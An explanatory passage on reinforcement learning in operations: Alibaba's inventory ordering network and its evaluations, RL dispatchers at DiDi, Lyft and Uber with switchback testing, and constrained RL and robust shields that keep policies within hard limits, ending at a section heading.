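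Here $q$ is the order, $I$ lists the stock on hand and on the way, and $\mathrm{tot}(I)$ is its total. The variable $x$ holds other information about the product, such as its category, supplier and upcoming promotions. The vector $f(x)$ holds short-term and long-term past demand, short-term and long-term forecast demand, and a constant. The network supplies the coefficients, $c(I, x)$. This is a base-stock rule in which the network recalculates the target for each order.

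Suppose a product has been selling about 70 units a week lately, and the network produces these coefficients:

| Demand feature | Value | Coefficient | Contribution to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent weekly sales | 70 | 0.2 | 14 |
| Long-term weekly sales | 60 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Forecast for next week | 90 | 1.0 | 90 |
| Weekly forecast, longer term | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Constant | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| **Target** | | | **160** |

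If the warehouse has 50 units and another 45 are on the way, the order is 160 − 95 = 65 units. With 180 units on hand or on the way, the subtraction gives −20, so the order is zero.

As in DirectBackprop, scaling by demand lets one network handle products with very different sales volumes. For a product that sells ten times as much, the same five coefficients give a target of 1,510. The program also rescales each product's sales and stock relative to that product's own history before the network receives them. The network can then learn from all products at once what a sudden rise in demand looks like, and multiplying by $f(x)$ converts its output back into units.

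### Why the structure guarantees nothing

An untrained network that outputs orders directly may keep ordering 65 units however full the warehouse is, while one that outputs a target stock level orders less as stock builds up, because existing stock is subtracted from the target. Training therefore starts from a sensible rule and has fewer mistakes to correct. In simulations with made-up demand, using a target also kept stock within a narrower range, so DDPG trained on each stock level more often and its cost estimates became accurate sooner.

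The network can still undo all of this, because it receives the stock level as an input. To order 500 units when it already has 1,000, it only has to produce a target of 1,500. Writing $y$ for total stock and $S(y)$ for the target, the order changes with stock at the rate

$$\frac{dq}{dy} = \frac{dS}{dy} - 1$$

whenever the order is above zero. If the target ignores stock, the rate is −1 and each extra unit in the warehouse cancels one unit of the order. If the target rises by more than one unit for each extra unit of stock, the rate is positive and the policy buys more the more it has. That is the runaway buying that Maggiar and colleagues' training penalty targets. DeepStock also makes it an unlikely place for training to end up, but neither method rules it out.

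Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, describes the structure as "guardrails" that force the system to follow basic inventory logic. A November 2025 draft of the paper also described Xie et al.'s method as restricting the policy space, unlike penalties. But the final version states that the structure does not restrict what the network can express. The only firm limits in the set-up are that an order can't be negative or exceed some maximum size. An operator who wants to guarantee, for example, that no product ever exceeds a year's stock has to check the orders separately.

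### The offline comparison

Alibaba trains on two measures rather than on profit, because unrecorded lost sales are hard to price. The *stockout rate* is the share of days that a product ends with no stock. The *turnover time* is average stock divided by average daily sales, so a product with 300 units in stock and 20 sales a day has a turnover time of 15 days. In the offline comparison, a one-point cut in the stockout rate was worth about as much as a two-day cut in turnover time.

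Xie et al. trained each version on 50,000 product histories from July to September 2024, used 5,000 more to decide when to stop training, and tested on 5,000 histories from February to April 2025. Each version got ten trials, which took ten days. The table compares each version with the one Alibaba chose, DDPG with both the target and the coefficients. Positive numbers mean the version did worse than Alibaba's choice. The last column combines the two measures at the two-to-one exchange rate.

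| Method | Structure | Stockout rate (points) | Turnover time (days) | Combined (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | None | +10.10 | +6.13 | +26.3 |
| DDPG | Target only | +6.03 | +6.46 | +18.5 |
| DDPG | Coefficients only | +4.41 | −0.41 | +8.4 |
| Differentiable simulator | None | +2.10 | −1.25 | +3.0 |
| Differentiable simulator | Target only | +2.18 | −2.81 | +1.6 |
| Differentiable simulator | Coefficients only | +1.74 | +3.80 | +7.3 |
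| Differentiable simulator | Both | +1.91 | +0.23 | +4.1 |

The structure greatly improved DDPG. It helped the differentiable simulator much less: the target improved results slightly, and the coefficients made the combined score worse. Alibaba's winning method beat Amazon's type of method by the equivalent of only 1.6 days, in one test period and after ten trials each. Xie et al. call that lead comfortable, but the table is better evidence that DDPG needs the structure than that DDPG is the better algorithm.

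Their smaller experiments suggest when each method does well. With ten simulated product histories, the differentiable simulator fitted the quirks of those ten and did worse than DDPG on new ones. With 20 histories of the same kind, it did best. In a separate simulated problem, adding the target cut the number of trials DDPG needed to overtake the differentiable simulator from 17 to 11, and the number PPO needed from 32 to 7. At one trial a day, that would save PPO more than three weeks, although these problems were tiny compared with Alibaba's.

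### The July 2024 pilot

Alibaba first used the policy live in July 2024, on 10% of its imported products. Xie et al. compared these with the other 90% using *difference-in-differences*, a method that subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in the treated group. For example, if turnover time fell from 60 days to 48 in the pilot group and from 40 to 38 in the rest, the estimated effect would be −12 − (−2) = −10 days. The real pilot cut turnover time by an estimated 9.53 days and the stockout rate by an estimated 0.83 percentage points.

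The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new policy. Alibaba's choice of products makes that doubtful. Xie et al. say that the company "cherry-picked" problematic products with great room for improvement. A product that has just had a few bad months, perhaps because a failed promotion left it overstocked, will often recover under any policy.

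Economists know this problem from job-training programmes. People tend to sign up after their earnings have dropped, a pattern called Ashenfelter's dip. *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* (Zhang, 2026) explains that if the drop is temporary, their earnings would rise again without any training, so difference-in-differences wrongly counts the recovery as an effect of the programme.

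Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, give a formula for the size of the error. Suppose that the choice of products depends only on what had happened by then, and that a fraction $\rho$ of any product's distance from the average persists into the next period. Then

$$\text{bias} = (\rho - 1)\times(\text{treated average} - \text{untreated average, before treatment})$$

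In the example, the pilot products started 20 days above the rest. If 70% of such a gap normally persists, the bias is −0.3 × 20 = −6 days, and the policy accounts for only four of the ten days. If the products had been slow for years and would have stayed slow, $\rho$ is close to 1 and the bias almost disappears. Xie et al. publish neither the starting gap nor its persistence, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 9.53 days was recovery. The improvement in both measures doesn't rule out recovery, since a group that mixes overstocked products with frequently sold-out ones would recover on both.

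The error can be large. Ghanem and colleagues reanalysed a US job-training programme that had also been studied in a randomized experiment. The estimated gain in annual earnings was $1,794 in the experiment, but $3,621 using difference-in-differences with an outside comparison group. Trainees had earned $12,119 less than that group beforehand, so a persistence of 0.85 would explain the whole discrepancy. A standard check for different trends before the programme did not reveal a problem. Adjusting for age, education and other characteristics removed about two thirds of the error.

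Tmall had used a more careful version of the method before. Rawat describes a trial of RL pricing, begun in 2018, in which the team compared products with others of similar brand, category and sales. The team also confirmed that two matched groups under the same pricing policy had similar values on the chosen index, 1.00 and 0.99. Xie et al. describe no such matching for the 2024 pilot and call their own analysis simple.

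### The full rollout

In April 2025, Alibaba extended the policy to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. To estimate the effect, it simulated what the old system would have ordered that month, using the actual order dates and delivery times. Turnover time was one day shorter than in the simulation for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no distinguishable difference in stockouts. Among domestic products, the reduction ranged from 4.04 days for the fastest sellers to 0.64 for the slowest. The domestic reduction was larger partly because the old domestic system had so many products to handle that it used a quicker, less thorough search for the best order.

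The one-day reduction is far smaller than the pilot's 9.53 days. Xie et al. attribute the gap to the pilot products' greater room for improvement, and recovery may also account for some of it. A 9.53-day reduction for a tenth of the imported products would by itself lower the average for all of them by 0.95 days, almost the entire April effect. The April results are broken down by sales volume, so they don't show whether the improvement was spread across the catalogue or came mostly from products that had been doing badly.

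The April comparison is also between a real result and a simulated one, so any error in the simulation counts as an effect of the policy. The simulation gives the old system the delivery times that the new system's orders produced, although Alibaba's earlier research found that delivery times depend on order size. Xie et al. report no check of the simulation against live results, such as the one Andaz and colleagues made at Amazon. They could have used the 13% of domestic products still on the old system for a live comparison, but did not.

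The last measurement compares July and August 2025 with the same months of 2024. Turnover time for imported products was 20% lower, and Alibaba told the researchers that stockouts had not become noticeably worse. Xie et al. chose July and August because neither month has major promotions. They acknowledge that many other things could have changed in a year and treat the result mainly as a sign that the system was stable.

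### What the smaller stock is worth

From the April results, Alibaba estimates that the policy reduced its stock by 350 million RMB, assuming average stock worth 5 billion RMB. The annual saving is much smaller, at about 13.3 million RMB. The 350 million is money that used to be tied up in goods and that Alibaba can release once. The 13.3 million is what it no longer pays each year to finance those goods, which implies a cost of capital of 3.8%:

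$$13.3 / 350 = 0.038$$

Columbia Business School converts these figures to about $50 million and $1.8 million. The second figure, the annual saving, leaves out any savings on storage and price cuts, as well as the cost of computing and staff. $1.8 million a year would not pay for many specialist scientists, so a system that needed a separate model for every product group could easily cost more than it saved.

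By the stock estimate, a reduction of 350 million RMB is 7% of the total, while turnover time for imported products fell by 20% between the two summers. Even allowing for differences between imported and domestic products, much of that 20% probably came from something other than the policy.

### Retraining every six weeks

Alibaba aims to retrain the network every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data. The old RL models needed retraining about as often, but there were many of them. The company has replaced manual tuning with Taguchi experiments, which test a small, balanced selection of settings instead of every combination. Targets that managers set in the ordering system, such as service levels, automatically become weights in the reward.

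Frequent retraining keeps the policy close to current demand, but each 90-day training window covers only about a quarter of the year. A network trained on July to September has no recent example of November's Singles' Day sales, though it does receive information on upcoming promotions. The offline test is somewhat reassuring because it used data from at least four months after the training period, a longer gap than the policy normally faces in use.

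Each retraining also produces a different network, and because one network now covers a million product-warehouse pairs, a bad one would affect all of them at once. Alibaba monitored turnover time and stockouts from the rollout through the summer of 2025, a period that included several retrainings, and reported no deterioration. Xie et al. do not describe releasing each new network gradually or reverting automatically to the old system. In automated trading, retraining this often would also raise the question of whether a retrained model counts as a new one.

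Retraining cannot correct the simulator's delivery model. DeepStock trains on the assumption that every order arrives complete after a fixed number of days. Xie et al. acknowledge that a policy trained this way may keep too little stock if delivery times vary a lot, but say that in their experience a simpler model trains better, which outweighs the loss of realism. They cite the live results as support but give no direct comparison with a more realistic model. Amazon's backtest suggested the opposite, as did Alibaba's own estimate of $31 million against $19 million for an algorithm that modelled suppliers.

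Timing may explain the disagreement. Alibaba made its earlier estimate during the pandemic, when suppliers often fell short, but measured DeepStock in 2024 and 2025. Those results are weak evidence of how the policy would perform in another shortage. Sales data from the latest 90 days would show the surge in demand, but in the simulator a double order would still arrive in full and on time.

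## Ride-hailing dispatch: learning while the system is running

Alibaba retrains its ordering policy about every six weeks, whereas DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, built a dispatcher that updates its estimates every ten seconds while it assigns real drivers to passengers. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which became the main dispatcher in one of DiDi's large international cities in December 2021. The system uses learning only to estimate how much it is worth to have a driver in each part of the city. A conventional matching algorithm then uses those estimates to decide who picks up whom. In a two-week live test in five cities, total driver income rose by 1.3% on average but fell in one city.

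### The value of being somewhere

A dispatcher that always sends the nearest driver ignores where the trip will leave that driver. A trip to a quiet suburb may mean half an hour without work afterwards, while a trip to the station may lead straight to another fare. DiDi's program keeps a table with one number for each location, $V(s)$, which is the income a driver there can expect for the rest of the day. Leaving out cancellations and discounting, the score for a possible match is the fare plus the change in location value:

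$$\text{score} = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the fare, $s$ is where the driver is now and $s'$ is where the trip ends. Suppose a driver's current location is worth 6. Trip A pays 10 and ends where the value is 5, so it scores 10 + 5 − 6 = 9. Trip B pays 8 and ends where the value is 9, so it scores 8 + 9 − 6 = 11, which is higher than A's score despite the lower fare.

The full matching weight also allows for cancellations and for business penalties, $f$, such as a long drive to the pickup:

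$$E = p\,\big[\,w_1\, r + w_2\,(V(s') - V(s)) - w_3\, f\,\big]$$

The probability $p$ that the trip will be completed can reverse the order. If A has a 90% chance of completion and B has a 70% chance, their scores become 8.1 and 7.7, so A ranks higher.

Every two seconds, the matching algorithm takes all waiting passengers and available drivers and finds the set of matches with the highest total score. This may not give each driver their best trip. Suppose a second driver, also in a location worth 6, is far from trip A's passenger and close to trip B's. After pickup penalties of 6 and 1, that driver scores 3 for A and 10 for B. Giving B to the first driver and A to the second totals 11 + 3 = 14, while giving A to the first and B to the second totals 9 + 10 = 19. The first driver therefore gets trip A, even though B scores higher for that driver.

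Keeping the conventional optimizer also limits the errors the learned part can cause. Bad values in the table can produce wasteful matches, but the optimizer never gives one driver two orders or sends two drivers to one passenger.

### Learning from trips that may not happen

After a match, the program compares the driver's old location value with what the match is now expected to bring, and moves the old value a small step, $\alpha$, in that direction:

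$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,p\,(r + \gamma V(s')) + (1-p)\,\gamma V(s) - V(s)\,\big]$$

If trip B has an 80% chance of completion, the step is 0.1 and there is no discounting, the update works as follows. The trip is worth 8 + 9 = 17 if it goes ahead, and if it falls through, the driver stays in a location worth 6. The expected total is 0.8 × 17 + 0.2 × 6 = 14.8, which is 8.8 more than the old value, so the location's value rises by 0.1 × 8.8, from 6 to 6.88. With discounting, waiting without an order slightly lowers the location's value.

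The program learns from real orders, so it doesn't need a simulated city during training. But it uses a prediction of whether each trip will take place instead of the actual outcome, because DiDi's infrastructure could not return outcomes quickly and reliably enough. The prediction comes from a separate model trained on past cancellations, and an error in that model affects both the matching weight and the location values.

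The table also starts at zero for every location and is unreliable early in the day. The team used a simulator to tune the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, which change as the day goes on. In one city, the best weight on the fare fell from 0.43 in the morning to 0.008 at night, while the weight on location value rose from 0.57 to 0.992. The learned values therefore count for more later in the day, when they are based on more data. Averaging recent fares in each area reduces the effect of temporary promotions, and putting all the terms on a common scale keeps a general price rise from changing the balance between them.

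The score gives a location the same value whether one driver is heading there or forty. If too many go, the location's value in the table falls only after some of them sit idle.

DiDi's live system left out one component of the simulated version that would have responded to actual results. This component set a minimum completion probability for any match, choosing a new minimum each minute from 41 options based on how many requests drivers had recently accepted and completed. A high minimum avoids wasted journeys at busy times but leaves too few matches at quiet times. DiDi could not run this control at scale because it had no simple way to get citywide performance figures in real time, or even with a slight delay.

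### Why the whole city has to switch

An A/B test that split passengers between two dispatchers would mislead in the same way as one that split shops sharing a warehouse, because both groups draw on the same drivers. The test would overstate the benefit of a new dispatcher that takes the best-placed drivers for its own passengers. It could also understate the benefit if the new dispatcher moved drivers towards an airport that was short of them, because passengers in the old group would get faster pickups there too.

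Ride-hailing companies therefore use switchback tests, which *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) describes as treating the city as a single unit. The two dispatchers take turns, so they no longer compete for drivers at the same moment, but each starts with the drivers where the other left them. This effect of one period on the next is called *carry-over*.

Suppose the new dispatcher eventually raises income by 2%, with the gain building evenly over two hours as drivers move to better places and fading evenly over two hours after the switch back. With three-hour periods, the average gain is 1.33% while the new dispatcher is running and 0.67% while the old one is. The measured difference is 0.67%, a third of the real effect. With half-hour periods, the measured difference would be zero, because the gain would rise while the new dispatcher is running and fall by the same amount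 while the old one is.

Carry-over can also make a dispatcher look better than it is. If a dispatcher takes the best-paying trips and leaves drivers stranded, it gets credit for the fares, while the dispatcher it is being compared with starts the next period with the stranded drivers.

One remedy is to discard the data from a *burn-in period* just after each switch. In the example, dropping the first two hours of each period recovers the full 2% but loses two thirds of the data. Another remedy is to switch less often, which *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) recommends for reducing carry-over error. That leaves fewer periods to compare, since two weeks contain 672 half-hour periods but only 112 three-hour ones. This matters because ride-hailing tests rarely last more than two weeks and are usually designed to detect effects of 0.5% to 2%, according to *Unraveling the Interplay between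 Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024).

Running a standard switchback test for longer reduces its error only slowly. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) proves that, under its model of carry-over, the error shrinks no faster than the inverse cube root of the test's length, so halving it takes a test at least eight times as long. A corrected estimator does much better, and burn-in periods also helped considerably in the paper's simulations.

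### DiDi's live results

DiDi switched between the new dispatcher and its standard, short-sighted one every three hours for two weeks. The table shows the change under the new dispatcher in each city.

| City | Calls in the test | Driver income | Completion rate | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4.46 million | +1.977% | +0.260% | +0.087% |
| II | 6.08 million | +1.255% | +0.680% | +0.530% |
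| IV | 1.04 million | +0.279% | +0.453% | +0.455% |
| V | 0.47 million | −0.739% | −0.822% | −0.867% |
| VI | 0.19 million | +0.145% | −1.102% | −0.300% |
| **Average, weighted by calls** | | **+1.342%** | **+0.422%** | **+0.296%** |

Cities I and II supplied 86% of the calls, so they largely determine the average. If each city counted equally, the rise in income would be 0.58%. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that short-sighted dispatch is already efficient in smaller cities, where drivers and passengers are sparse. They publish no margins of error for these figures, so the small gains and losses in Cities IV to VI could be noise. The results support launching in the two biggest cities but give little reason to launch in the others.

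The simulator had predicted the direction of the results in the two cities that appeared in both tests, but not always their size. In City II, it predicted a 1.36% rise in income, close to the live figure. In City I, it predicted rises of 4.28% in income and 7.08% in the answer rate, but the live rises were 1.98% and 0.09%. The team calls the simulator "fairly realistic". That description fits the City II result, but the simulator overstated the answer-rate gain in City I by a factor of about 80, which makes it unreliable for predicting that measure. The live system lacked the minimum-probability control and had to follow business rules tuned for the old dispatcher.

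After the full launch, the team estimated a much larger effect of about 5.3%. It could not use a switchback because only one dispatcher was running in the city. Instead, it used a variant of difference-in-differences, with a weighted mix of other cities to estimate what would have happened without the change.

The later figure of 5.3% can't be compared directly with the 1.342%, which measures driver income alone. The 5.3% combines several performance measures using a formula that DiDi withheld. It also covers one city instead of five, at a different time of year, and depends on how well the other cities predict that one. The team argues that switchbacks tend to underestimate long-term effects, which is plausible for three-hour periods, but it also names seasonal changes as a possible cause of the gap. The system had been running only briefly, and the team said firm conclusions would have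 to wait.

### Lyft's dispatcher

Lyft, a US ride-hailing company, launched a similar system across all its markets in 2021. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre et al., 2023) explains that the company had learned during the pandemic how badly it needed algorithms that adapt to shocks. Earlier RL dispatchers learned from a large set of past trips and then stayed fixed for a week or more. Lyft's system continually updates its estimate of a driver's future earnings, using current requests, fares, driver positions and matching outcomes.

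Suppose two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am. One goes on to earn $300, and the other earns $150 and logs off early. The value of being in Oakland at 7 am is the average, $225. As at DiDi, these values feed a conventional optimizer, which runs every few seconds.

Lyft's main safeguard is a value function that people can inspect. It adds up contributions from nearby map squares, times of day and vehicle types, and engineers can plot the result on a map. The team rejected deep neural networks as too opaque for a critical system. Sharing contributions between neighbouring squares also gives a reasonable estimate for places with few recent trips. The optimizer still filters the candidate matches, and the team tested the method in simulators before going live.

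Despite these measures, an early version overlooked some complications of the real market, such as drivers receiving their next trip before finishing the current one or swapping passengers after a match, and recommended worse matches in a significant number of cases. Azagirre and colleagues describe no automatic return to the old matching weights if the learned values go wrong.

The estimated values responded to a shock in Miami. They rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and returned to similar levels several days later. An adaptive system should behave this way, but sensible estimates don't by themselves prove that the matches improved.

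To measure that, Lyft switched the system on and off across its markets for about a month in 2021. It paired neighbouring periods, using the new system in one and the old in the other, and reversed the order in the second week. A busy slot such as Monday morning therefore counted once for each system. Lyft also discarded data from around each switch.

Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so the team concluded it needed periods of more than four hours, which is unusually long for Lyft. If DiDi's cities settled as slowly, its drivers were still adjusting for most of each three-hour period. This is the best support for DiDi's claim that its test understated the effect.

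Lyft's system cut the share of requests for which it could find no driver by 13%, and rider cancellations by 3%. Five-star ratings rose by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated that millions of additional rides brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Azagirre and colleagues say that drivers also gained "higher earnings opportunities", but they give no figure for driver pay.

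### Uber's weekly retraining

Uber chose to retrain its deep network every week rather than have it learn live. In *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*, Uber's engineers explain that stability is a priority because dispatch decisions affect how real people move around. The network is trained on recent driver movements, including idle time, and is used in over 400 cities. As at DiDi and Lyft, it supplies a value to the matching system, which then makes the matches.

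The engineers regularly compare the network's values with what drivers later earned. If accuracy drops, the matching system automatically relies on the network less. It thus returns gradually to the incumbent method without needing anyone on call in each of 400 cities. Neither DiDi's 2022 paper nor Lyft's describes a similar mechanism. The drawback is slower adaptation, since a new network is deployed only once a week. In switchback tests, driver earnings rose by 0.52% and rider cancellations fell by 2.2%.

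### Holding back a match

DiDi's more recent work applies learning to a different decision, whether to delay a possible match for a few seconds in case a better one appears. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) describes a system now used across Brazil. The system uses a *contextual bandit*, a simpler form of RL that chooses an action for the current situation without modelling the states that follow. The bandit sorts each driver-passenger pair into a tier, from promising to poor, and a separate table gives the delay for each tier.

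The team calculates that table to limit needless holds to about 1% of the pairs that would have led to a completed trip. Staff can read the table, adjust it without retraining the bandit and restore an earlier version. But the limit comes from recent logs, so a sudden change in traffic can cause the system to exceed it before anyone recalculates the table.

Live tests of simplified versions showed that such a system can easily do harm. When the team replaced the table with a flat 30-second delay for the worst tier, completed trips fell by 2.74% and driver income by 3.30%. That loss is more than six times the full system's gain, and working drivers bore it during the experiment.

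A successor, *ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), replaced the hand-written reward with a model trained on pairs of related events from DiDi's logs, such as two attempts to match the same passenger. The model learns to score the attempt that ended in a completed trip above the one that did not. This removes the need to decide how many cancellations equal a minute's wait. But no pair contains two completed trips, so the model is never directly trained to prefer a completed trip with a two-minute wait over one with a ten-minute wait.

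The new policy learns in a simulator, not in live operation. To check the simulator, the team ran the existing policy in it and compared the results with a week of real operation. The share of pairs in each tier differed by 0.46 percentage points on average, and hold rates by city and hour had a correlation of 0.94. This is good evidence that the simulator is accurate under the old policy, but weaker evidence that it is accurate under a new one, which may create situations the old one never did. Once the new policy was running, alarms and rollback controls covered changes in its behaviour and in service.

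A third DiDi system, *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), replaces the optimizer with a neural network trained on completed trips without RL. The network builds the whole set of matches one at a time. After each choice, the program removes every other match that involves the same driver or passenger. This ensures that no one is matched twice, which the optimizer used to guarantee. DiDi's older engine takes over automatically if the network times out, fails or produces malformed output, but not if the matches are valid but poor.

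The GenMatch team also tested the 2022 RL dispatcher in simulations of three cities. It completed 0.5% to 0.7% fewer trips than DiDi's current conventional pipeline, and pickups took slightly longer. The simulations don't overturn the 2022 live results, because the conventional pipeline has changed since then and the cities may differ. But they suggest that a lead of about 1% can disappear as the rest of the system improves.

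### Drivers' pay and passengers' waiting

All three newer systems went through live switchback tests in 2025 or 2026.

| | EXHOLD | ALIGN-HOLD | GenMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Hand-set thresholds | EXHOLD | Conventional pipeline |
| Length of test | 21 days | 28 days | 14 days |
| Length of each period | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Driver income | +0.50% | +0.64% | +2.99% |
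| Time from request to acceptance | −1.80% | −0.20% (not significant) | not reported |
| Pickup time | not reported | not reported | −1.84% |

Delaying matches did not make passengers wait longer for a driver to accept, which had been the obvious risk. But the tests used short periods, so they would largely miss any effect that builds up over hours as drivers end up in different places. This limitation matters less for a delay of a few seconds than for a dispatcher that redistributes drivers around a city.

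The driver income figures are totals, so they can rise without any driver earning more per trip. Under ALIGN-HOLD, the completion rate rose by 0.57%, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.64% rise in income. Under GenMatch, drivers completed 3.84% more trips for 2.99% more income, so income per trip fell by about 0.8%. Drivers may still have been better off, because they spent less unpaid time driving to each pickup, but confirming this would require data on hourly earnings after fuel.

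A total also doesn't show which drivers gain. In the earlier example, the program chooses trip B because the driver will finish in a good place for the next fare. A driver who is about to go home gets the lower fare from trip B but doesn't take the next trip that was meant to make up for it.

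## Warehouses, trains and plants: keeping hard limits

DiDi's optimizer never sends two drivers to one passenger, however bad the learned values are. Warehouses, railways and industrial plants need similar guarantees. A store has limited capacity, a compressor needs servicing by a certain day, and two robots can't occupy the same spot. RL training doesn't guarantee by itself that a policy will respect these limits, so developers either have a conventional program enforce them or check the policy's actions before carrying them out. The best live test of such checks was outside logistics, on the cooling systems of two commercial sites.

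### Why a penalty is not a limit

Suppose a cold store has room for 100 pallets and can order up to 70 each evening for the next morning. On nine mornings in ten, 30 pallets are still there when the delivery arrives. On the tenth, there are 60 because a lorry has failed to collect. Each pallet ordered brings in £10 of profit. An order of 40 always fits and earns £400, while an order of 70 earns £700 but overflows the store by 30 pallets on one morning in ten.

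A developer might subtract £2,000 from the reward for each overflow. That lowers the expected reward of the large order by £200, to £500, which is still more than the £400 from the smaller order. The best policy under this reward therefore overflows the store on one morning in ten. The penalty has to exceed £3,000 before the smaller order has the higher expected reward. Even a penalty of £3,200 would be too small if the profit per pallet rose to £12, because the break-even point would rise to £3,600.

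A penalty of a million pounds would solve this example, but not a realistic one. A network that learns by trial and error has to overflow the store many times before it learns not to, and it may still choose badly in situations it has rarely met. Deciding how large the penalty for a breach should be is also hard. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) found it very hard to get specific penalty values for the limits in their buildings.

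### Constrained RL: a limit on the average

A *constrained Markov decision process* records breaches as a separate cost, with its own limit, instead of mixing them into the reward. Let $J_r$ be a policy's expected reward, $J_c$ its expected cost and $d$ the limit. The usual way to solve the problem introduces a *Lagrange multiplier*, $\lambda$, which works like a penalty that training adjusts:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

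After each batch of training, the program raises $\lambda$ if the measured cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below.

Suppose the cold store may overflow on at most 5% of mornings, and $\lambda$ starts at £2,000. The policy orders 70 and overflows on 10% of mornings, five points too many. With a step size of 2,000, $\lambda$ rises by 2,000 × 0.05 = £100. After about ten batches, it passes £3,000 and the policy switches to orders of 40. Overflows stop, so $\lambda$ falls and the large orders return. Over time, the policy orders 70 on half the mornings and 40 on the rest. It earns £550 on average and overflows on exactly 5% of mornings.

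This meets the limit as written, but the store still overflows about 18 times a year. Setting the limit to zero would eventually stop the overflows in this example, but $\lambda$ rises only after they have happened, so the limit can't hold from the first day of training.

The multiplier can also be hard to tune. Rawat describes a DeepMind system that compresses YouTube videos under a limit on data use. The team found that no single multiplier suited every video and the method performed poorly. They instead rewarded the program for beating its own past record, judged first on how far it exceeded the limit and then on picture quality. The program still exceeded the limit on 20% of test videos, compared with 64% for the existing encoder.

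### Eight algorithms on nine industrial problems

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight constrained RL algorithms on nine simulated planning problems. Most use a multiplier or an adjustable penalty. A problem counted as solved if an algorithm came within 35% of the best possible reward and kept its violation cost below 25. The table shows the range of costs across the eight algorithms. Each problem has its own measure of cost, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

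| Problem | Lowest cost | Highest cost | Solved by any algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock in a supply network | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Switching power stations on and off | 0 | 153 | Yes |
| Batteries on a power grid | 0.02 | 120,440 | Yes |
| Building power stations and lines | 0 | 689,140 | Yes |
| Compressor maintenance | 20 | 11,676 | Yes |
| Factory batches, fixed machines | 71 | 84 | No |
| Factory batches, choice of machines | 71 | 84 | No |
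| Blending liquids to a specification | 180 | 33,597 | No |
| Making liquid gases | 11,748 | 28,864 | No |

The maintenance problem shows why reward and violations should be reported separately. Two algorithms ran the compressors at a cost of 274, but their violation scores were over 11,000 because they let maintenance deadlines pass and left demand unmet. The only algorithm that stayed within the violation limit had a cost of 1,273.

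In the supply network, keeping stock within limits was evidently much easier than doing so profitably. No algorithm broke a limit during testing, but the algorithms' rewards ranged from −14,387 to 7,599. A conventional rule that orders a fixed amount whenever stock falls to a threshold earned 10,949, close to the maximum of 11,266.

The problems that RL left unsolved are small. The blending task has four tanks and six time periods, and a standard optimization solver can find the best plan that stays within every limit. The RL algorithms struggle because they improve a policy through small adjustments, but a slight change to a batch can make the whole later schedule impossible. Ramanujam and colleagues also left random events out of most of the problems, which should have made them easier.

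### Shields

A *shield* is a program that checks each proposed action and blocks those that could break a limit. In the cold store, the shield's model predicts that up to 60 pallets may remain in the morning, so the shield allows orders of at most 40. If the policy proposes 70, the shield cuts the order to 40. The store never overflows, even during training. It earns £400 a morning, so ruling out overflows costs £150 a morning compared with the 5% limit.

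Some limits require the shield to look ahead. Suppose three compressors need servicing by the end of Thursday and one crew can service one a day. Keeping all three running on Tuesday breaks no rule that day, but it leaves only two days for three services, so at least one will miss the deadline. The shield therefore has to force the first service on Tuesday.

The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the developer forgot to include failed collections, the shield would be set for 30 pallets every morning and allow orders of 70, and the store would overflow as often as it did without a shield. If two lorries failed on the same day and left 90 pallets, even an order of 40 would overflow the store.

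Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address the case where the model comes from limited data. For each probability, they use a range that contains the true value with high confidence, rather than a single estimate, and design the shield for the worst value in that range.

Suppose the logs cover 150 mornings with 15 failed collections, and the owner accepts a 5% chance of overflow. A shield that uses the 10% estimate lets the policy order 70 half the time, since half of 10% is 5%. If the true failure rate is 15%, the store overflows on 7.5% of mornings, which is above the limit. Hoeffding's inequality, a statistical bound, puts the true rate at no more than 20% with 95% confidence. A robust shield would therefore allow the large order only a quarter of the time, and at a true rate of 15% the store would overflow on 3.75%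 of mornings.

More data makes the shield less restrictive. If the failure rate were still 10% in ten years of logs, the upper bound would fall to 12% and the shield would allow the large order 42% of the time.

In the paper, the accepted risk covers a whole run of decisions, so the shield also tracks how much of it remains. Let $y$ be the remaining risk, $\rho(a)$ the probability that the policy takes action $a$, and $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ the set of plausible probabilities for the next state. Let $v_a(s')$ be the risk that the policy may still take from the next state onwards, or 1 if the limit has already been broken. In simplified form, the shield allows a choice if

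$$\sum_a \rho(a)\,\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[v_a(s')\big]\;\le\; y$$

In the cold store, this is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. The allowance $v_a(s')$ can't be lower than the risk the most careful policy would face from that state, which is how the shield accounts for future risk.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for every probability in the range. In their experiments, shields built on single estimates sometimes broke the limit, while the robust ones kept it and permitted higher rewards as data accumulated. The method needs data from earlier operation or a simulator before it starts, and it has to sort situations into a finite number of types. It also can't account in advance for a change of haulage company that makes the old logs misleading.

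### An uncertainty margin and a way back

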